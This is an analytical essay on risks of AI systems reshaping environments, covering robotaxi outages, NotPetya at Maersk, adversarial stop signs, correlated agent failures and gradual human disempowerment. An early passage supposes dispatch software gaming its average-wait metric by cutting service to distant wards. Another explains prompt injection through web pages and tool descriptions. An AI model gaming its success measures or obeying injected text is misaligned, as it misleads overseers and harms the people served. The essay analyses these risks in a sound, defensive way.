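Agents already write interfaces and instructions for other agents, and they could design warehouses, timetables or whole hospitals. A mistake in a design can do more lasting harm than a mistake in a single task such as a delivery, because a bad layout affects every person and machine that later uses it. If an agent designs a form with no space for an unusual complaint, the systems that process the form may never receive the complaint, even if they work perfectly.

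Human designers make such mistakes too, and the earlier worry that people end up adjusting to their machines applies whether the designer is a human or an AI. But an AI designer could make far more of these choices, faster than anyone could review them, and it might have an objective of its own. Suppose the hospital lets its dispatch software redraw the delivery timetable. The software could shorten the average wait by offering distant wards only one delivery a day, because the average would leave out the requests those wards could no longer make. In the terms of the four-step argument, the software would have changed the task that people check instead of doing it better.

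To guard against this, the hospital can let the software propose a timetable but have somebody else choose the measures of success, which the software shouldn't be able to change. The hospital can also try the timetable on a few wards first and keep the old one ready, which is much harder to do with a building.

A layout can also meet its stated objective and still be unfair. Robbins warns that an envelope may itself be unethical. For example, if public money goes into roads for driverless cars, people who can't afford those cars may be left with crumbling roads. A safety test would not detect this, since the cars might run perfectly.

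### When moving the problem is progress

Despite the difficulties in the hospital, restructuring can still help because it gives the hospital specific things to test. Nobody knows how to test whether a powerful system has good values in general, but the hospital can check from its records whether any blood sample waited longer than 20 minutes. It can run the dispatch software on last year's requests and examine the longest waits instead of the average. It can close a corridor without warning, see how long the software takes to respond, and time the porters who take over. An outside auditor could repeat these checks without understanding how the software reaches its decisions.

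McDermid and colleagues describe how engineers organise such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a defined environment. This is expensive because each safety case covers only one use and environment. Twenty hospitals with different corridors need twenty assessments, and a hospital that moves a ward has to check whether the old argument still applies.

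This approach works best when harm appears quickly and people can trace it to its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. After a car crash, investigators can usually establish whether the car was at fault, and its maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so companies have had less reason to change them. A late blood sample is more like a crash, but a ward gradually ceasing to ask for deliveries is more like the effects of social media, because the records would show fewer requests and no failures.

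Moving the problem helps much less when the agent can influence its own test, when its task is too broad for anyone to define success, or when it can do serious damage before anyone checks the records. A shop can set a fixed limit on refunds and check every evening that the agent kept to it. But if the shop gives an agent a week to "improve the business" and access to all its accounts, it has no comparable rule to check and would have to depend on the agent's alignment.

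## Accidents, attacks and control over shared infrastructure

In many restructured environments, machines can be simple because a shared map, network or control system does part of their work, but they stop when that system stops. Engineers call it common-cause failure when one fault disables many machines that depend on the same thing. For example, a hospital could test each of its delivery robots for months and still lose all of them at once if the one program that assigns their trips fails.

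### A thousand machines and one service

Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, and each is down on 1% of days. On an average day, 10 are down. If they break down independently, the number stays fairly close to 10, with a standard deviation of about 3. On the worst day of a typical year, about 20 would be down, and 30 spares would be enough on practically every day for thousands of years.

Suppose the machines themselves never break, but they all need one online service that is down on 1% of days. The average is still 10, but every machine works on about 361 days of the year and none work on the other three or four. Spare machines don't help unless they can work without the service.

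Most real fleets are somewhere in between. If N machines each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two of them, the variance of the number down (the square of the standard deviation) is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For the 1,000 machines, the standard deviation is 3.1 when ρ is 0, 10.4 when ρ is 0.01 and 99.5 when ρ is 1. A correlation of 0.01 is far too small to notice by watching two machines.

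Sharing a service can still be the right choice. If specialists run it so well that it is down only 0.1% of the time, the average number of machines out of service falls from 10 to 1, although the worst day is as bad as before. A company should accept that risk if its losses are proportional to the number of machines stopped. A city might not, because traffic can get around one stalled robotaxi much more easily than around hundreds.

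### Perrow and his critics

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies make serious accidents inevitable, however well people manage them. He developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains the two properties the theory depends on. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects many others. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators may not see or understand in time.

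The 1,000 machines that depend on one service are tightly coupled but not complex, since the dependence is easy to understand. Perrow worried more about several small failures that combine unexpectedly. He concluded that people shouldn't build systems that are both complex and tightly coupled if an accident would be catastrophic.

Dulac and colleagues think this is too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy Perrow considered was redundancy, meaning backups and extra safety devices. They agree that redundancy adds complexity and can cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen the coupling. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and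 keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

Another group of researchers had argued against Perrow that well-run organisations could operate complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents, citing air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Dulac and colleagues reply that these two systems are safe largely because they are loosely coupled. This supports Perrow's view that tight coupling makes accidents more likely, but undermines his conclusion that accidents are inevitable.

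Restructuring can make a system more or less prone to accidents. A fence reduces the number of things that can interact, whereas a central controller makes every machine depend on the same program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly warns that applying Perrow's theory of accidents to an AI system requires identifying the particular interactions. The interactions during a power cut in San Francisco are unusually well documented.

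### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car would also send a request to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and wait for the answer.

In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the requests for confirmation rose far above normal, the agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service about 55 minutes later.

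Queues can get worse this abruptly whenever demand exceeds capacity. Suppose, as an invented example, that the remote agents can answer 10 requests a minute. If 8 arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If 12 arrive, the queue grows by 2 a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the next to join will wait 12 minutes. The waiting cars block traffic, which can lead to more requests. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free one car before another could move. That is difficult if the remote system treats each car as independent.

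The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They also made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and appeared, from the company's records, to require outside help. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had nothing to do with dark signals. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo had only 829 cars in the area, so this figure probably counts stops rather than cars.

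A small share of the stops did real harm. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller waited 53 minutes.

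Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The evidence mostly supports him. Each car that waited for confirmation was behaving as its engineers intended, and the trouble arose because hundreds of cars waited at once.

Waymo has since added an automatic alert for sudden rises in such requests. It can also mark an area as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (ABC7 News, 2026) quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars in a marked area no longer need to contact a remote agent at dark traffic lights. This should prevent the same queue, but it also gives the cars a new shared input. If somebody marked the wrong area, the mistake would affect every car in it.

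A robotaxi fleet can also stop all at once when nothing is wrong in the city around it, which a hundred human taxi drivers would be very unlikely to do. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan, some on overpasses, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

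### NotPetya at Maersk's terminals

An attacker can deliberately cause a common-cause failure. In late June 2017, a computer worm called NotPetya spread from tax-accounting software that many companies used in Ukraine. It displayed a ransom demand but seems to have been made to destroy data. It hit the shipping company Maersk, whose chief executive estimated that about 7,000 companies were affected (Los Angeles Times, *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million*, 2017).

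The worm infected 17 terminals run by Maersk's subsidiary APM Terminals, according to a Dutch broadcaster cited in Maritime Professional's *Cyber Attack Hits 17 APM Container Terminals* (2017). Maersk's ships kept sailing. The chief executive told investors that the affected terminals couldn't move cargo for up to two days. Two days seems low, since APM's terminal in Los Angeles was closed from 27 June to 1 July.

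APM's two terminals in Rotterdam allow a rough comparison. DutchNews.nl's *Smart port in Rotterdam confounded by cyber attack* (2017) reported that the older one partly reopened on the Friday, three days after the attack, because its cranes could work independently of the computer network. The fully automated terminal, Maasvlakte II, was still shut, and Fortune (2017) reported that it could release imports only from the following Monday. Two terminals are too few to measure how much automation slows a recovery, but it is clear enough that the older one reopened sooner because people could operate its cranes by hand, which they could not do at Maasvlakte II.

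The terminals needed cargo records as well as working cranes. The Maritime Executive's *APM-Run Terminal May Have Had Cyber Loopholes* (2017) reports that they closed for a week because staff had lost access to the records of who owned the cargo and where it was going. In 1950 a dockworker could see that a sack held coffee, but a yard full of identical boxes is usable only with a database, so the standard that simplified handling also made the records indispensable.

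Maersk had a backup system but didn't start it for fear that the worm would infect it too, an executive told Fox Business. Backups on the same network offer little protection against such attacks. Employees improvised with WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes while technicians reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. According to CIO Dive, the company's chairman said that such a job would normally take six months and that volume fell by only 20% in the meantime. Maersk put the cost at $250 million to $300 million in its *2017 Annual Report*.

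The NotPetya worm attacked ordinary Windows computers and stopped conventional terminals as well as the automated one, so rebuilding the port for automation was not what let it in. But the recovery depended heavily on people who could work without the system, and improvising will be harder at a port that employs fewer of them.

### Altered signs, hidden instructions and sealed boxes

Restructured environments often contain marks that machines can read easily, but other people can often alter these marks with little effort. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. An image classifier then classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory picture and in 85% of frames filmed from a moving car.

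The classifier was a research model, not a complete driving system. A robotaxi's map may also record the stop sign, which gives the car a second source of that information. But an attacker who changed the map could affect the whole fleet, whereas stickers on the sign affect only the cars that pass it.

Some attacks exploit a machine's safeguards. In 2023 activists in San Francisco found they could disable a robotaxi by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car stayed still until somebody removed the cone, which a human driver could have done in a few seconds.

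Web content creates a similar problem for software agents. A page, email or document can contain text that a person would miss or ignore but that an agent might treat as an instruction. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives both the user's request and the page's content as text, with no firm boundary between what it should obey and what it should only read. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. A declared tool gives an attacker fewer places to hide such text, but the agent also reads the tool's description, which could contain malicious instructions.

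Attackers benefit from scale. A hostile page that misleads an agent only once in 1,000 visits will still succeed about 1,000 times if agents visit it a million times. Companies can reduce the damage by limiting what an agent can do after reading untrusted material.

Shipping containers have the opposite weakness, since they are designed to hide differences. Sealing them keeps thieves out but also stops customs officers from seeing inside. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime has estimated that officials inspect less than 2% of containers worldwide. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office reported in 2016 that officials took X-ray or similar images of about 5% of arriving containers, though nearly all of them passed through radiation detectors. A 2007 law required every US-bound container to be scanned at a foreign port by 2012, but the government has repeatedly postponed the deadline.

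If officers opened 2% of containers at random, a smuggler who sent ten would have an 82% chance that they opened none. In practice they choose containers whose records look suspicious, which lowers the chances of a careless smuggler and raises those of one who imitates an ordinary importer. Opening every container would bring back much of the labour that containers removed. Maersk says it ships about 13 million forty-foot containers a year. If two people took four hours to unpack, check and repack each one, Maersk's containers alone would require about 52,000 full-time workers.

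### General agents can share a flaw too

A general agent depends less on any one interface. Suppose a site's agent interface and its ordinary pages each fail 1% of the time, independently. An agent that can use only the agent interface can reach the site 99% of the time, while one that can also use the pages can reach it 99.99% of the time. This flexibility would have helped at Rotterdam, provided the agent didn't run on the infected network.

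But thousands of general agents may run on one model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the reasoning about the 1,000 machines to these agents. Faults in separate models average out as the number of agents grows, but a fault in a shared model reaches every agent at once. Backups and monitoring help much less with a shared fault than with separate ones. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and it leaves open how to estimate the real risks.

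Using more agents to check each other may therefore provide less protection than it appears. If three independent checkers each miss 5% of errors, all three miss only one error in 8,000. If they share a model and its blind spots, all three could miss one in 20. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that even different models often have overlapping training data and similar designs, so buying from two companies doesn't make their mistakes independent.

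Shared mistakes can also reinforce each other. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies agents in financial markets, where each agent's actions change the conditions the others respond to. If many agents misread a fall in price the same way and sell, the price falls further and seems to confirm the mistake. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) treats unintended convergence as a new risk from AI, and says that correlated behaviour by people is always intentional. That claim is too strong, since people can join a bank run without coordinating. The paper's point that many critical functions depend on a few cloud and model providers is more convincing.

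AI systems and the infrastructure they control can depend on each other, so a fault in either could disable the other. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of AI systems controlling the water supply that cools the data centres on which AI runs.

Critics fear that one algorithm used throughout a field such as hiring or lending would shut the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing an algorithm raises this risk, and they warn against relying on a quick analogy with farms that plant a single crop. Their argument is about individual decisions and gives no reason to think a simultaneous outage is less likely. But it is a reminder that variety has drawbacks too, since five mediocre models may do more harm in total than one good one.

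Neither approach is clearly safer when judged only on common-cause failure. A fault in a narrow system usually stops one kind of work, and people notice quickly. A flaw in a general model could affect a port, a bank and a hospital in the same week, and the agents might do the wrong thing instead of stopping. But the model's developer can correct the flaw for everyone at once. A system that runs a general model in a restructured environment depends on both, so its owner has to plan for the loss of either.

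### Whoever controls the interface

A shared standard also gives power to whoever can change it. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms for the interface that businesses use to send WhatsApp messages. From 15 January 2026, companies whose main product was a general AI assistant could no longer use the interface, while Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. Meta argued that it had built the interface for businesses serving their customers, and that the chatbots strained its systems.

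The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Meta in December 2025. Later that month, Italy's competition authority ordered the company to suspend the terms while it carried out its own investigation. Meta's explanation may be partly true, since heavy automated traffic is expensive to serve. But rival companies had built products around an interface that Meta owned, and Meta could withdraw their access by changing its terms.

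A general agent that can use the ordinary screens has some protection against this, but not much if the owner objects. Amazon, for example, sued Perplexity over an agent that used the same pages as human shoppers.

Container shipping mostly escaped this kind of control. McLean's company gave up its patent rights so that the standard corner fitting could draw on its design, and anyone can now build a compatible box or crane. The industry had more trouble sharing data. Maersk and IBM launched the TradeLens platform to exchange shipping records, but some rival lines were reluctant to join a system that a competitor had helped create. In 2022, the two companies announced that they would close TradeLens because the industry had not collaborated widely enough.

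Control of a map also matters, because a robotaxi company decides which districts its cars serve, and a neighbourhood outside the boundary gets no service however much its residents would pay. Public authorities can use digital boundaries too. San Francisco expects Waymo to obey electronic orders that keep its cars away from emergency scenes, which could clear a street faster than a police officer directing each car. Such an order is less useful if the company acts on it slowly, and SFCTA reports that city officials found Waymo's response times unacceptably slow.

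### People who have to adapt

The San Francisco hearing also raised the question of who should do the work that robotaxis leave to people. City officials said that removing robotaxis was not the city's responsibility, and Waymo agreed that the process relied too heavily on emergency crews. The company says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. This training is sensible, but it takes the time of people who never chose to use a robotaxi, and the price of a ride doesn't cover that time.

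Pedestrians may face larger demands. In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that people should help driverless cars by behaving lawfully and considerately. Brooks objected that a technology whose makers had promised to eliminate traffic deaths now seemed to require everyone else to change their behaviour. In 2019 the New York Times reported that an unnamed car industry official had suggested installing gates at street corners that would open periodically to let people cross.

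Cautious driverless cars create an incentive for such proposals. The planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball argued in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) that people normally hesitate to step in front of traffic because a driver might not stop. If they know a driverless car will always stop, they can cross whenever they like, and the cars will be slow in busy districts. A city could accept this as a benefit to pedestrians or fence pedestrians off to keep the cars moving.

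American cities largely favoured cars over pedestrians in the 1920s, when motoring groups promoted the idea of "jaywalking" and new laws restricted where people could cross. Some places have recently relaxed these rules. Since 2023, California police have been able to stop a jaywalker only if there is an immediate danger of a collision, and New York City legalised jaywalking in 2024. Robotaxis have expanded in California anyway, so they evidently don't require restrictions on pedestrians.

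Floridi hoped that designers who could foresee what a technology would require of people would find ways to reduce the burden. Sometimes this takes a law, as in Philadelphia, which banned most cashless shops in 2019 to protect customers without bank cards. Taking only cards makes payments simpler for a shop to process, but the law makes most shops keep accepting cash, which more people can use.

### Harm without a misaligned machine

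In all these cases, someone could in principle find and repair the fault. Some researchers fear a slower kind of failure, in which every machine does roughly what its owner wants but people as a whole still lose control.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story in which companies that automate their management grow faster than the rest and increasingly trade with each other, until people can no longer follow or regulate what they do. Shareholders are content because profits are rising. The companies eventually use up resources that people need to live. If any one company held back, a competitor would take over its role, so making one machine or manager more responsible wouldn't change the outcome. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process.

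*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, who might refuse an order. If AI can fill these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system seeks power. Losses of human influence in different institutions can reinforce each other, for example if companies that need few workers use their wealth to shape the law. The paper argues that the loss of influence could be permanent.

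The 2024 dock strike is a small example of this mechanism. The dockworkers won their pay rise partly because the ports couldn't run without them. Employers at fully automated ports would have had much less reason to negotiate, which helps explain why the union wanted a ban on such ports as well as higher pay.

One objection to Critch's story is that aligned machines would warn their owners. If an AI adviser could see that a company's policy would eventually ruin its shareholders, it should tell them and help them negotiate a better arrangement with other companies. This makes the story less likely, but a warning doesn't remove the incentive to let others act first, as in the example of the shared loading area. Governments sometimes solve such problems, as when they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and good advice from AI might help them do so more often.

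Another objection is that people would still own property and vote. Kulveit and colleagues compare the danger to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments need less from their citizens and are often less accountable to them. Norway has remained democratic despite its oil wealth, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived. That suggests losing economic leverage is dangerous but not decisive. The argument rests on scenarios and historical comparisons, and nobody has measured how much of an institution's good behaviour depends on its need for human labour.

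*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more modestly that an organisation can cause serious harm without a malicious person or a misaligned AI, because choices that look reasonable to each department can combine badly. It adds that dividing responsibility can improve safety if each person's role and power to intervene are clear.

Both restructuring and general agents could reduce the need for people in this way, but restructuring would be harder to reverse. A person could take a job back from a general agent after some training, because the workplace would still suit people. A company that had rebuilt its site with no room for people to work would have to rebuild it again before they could return.
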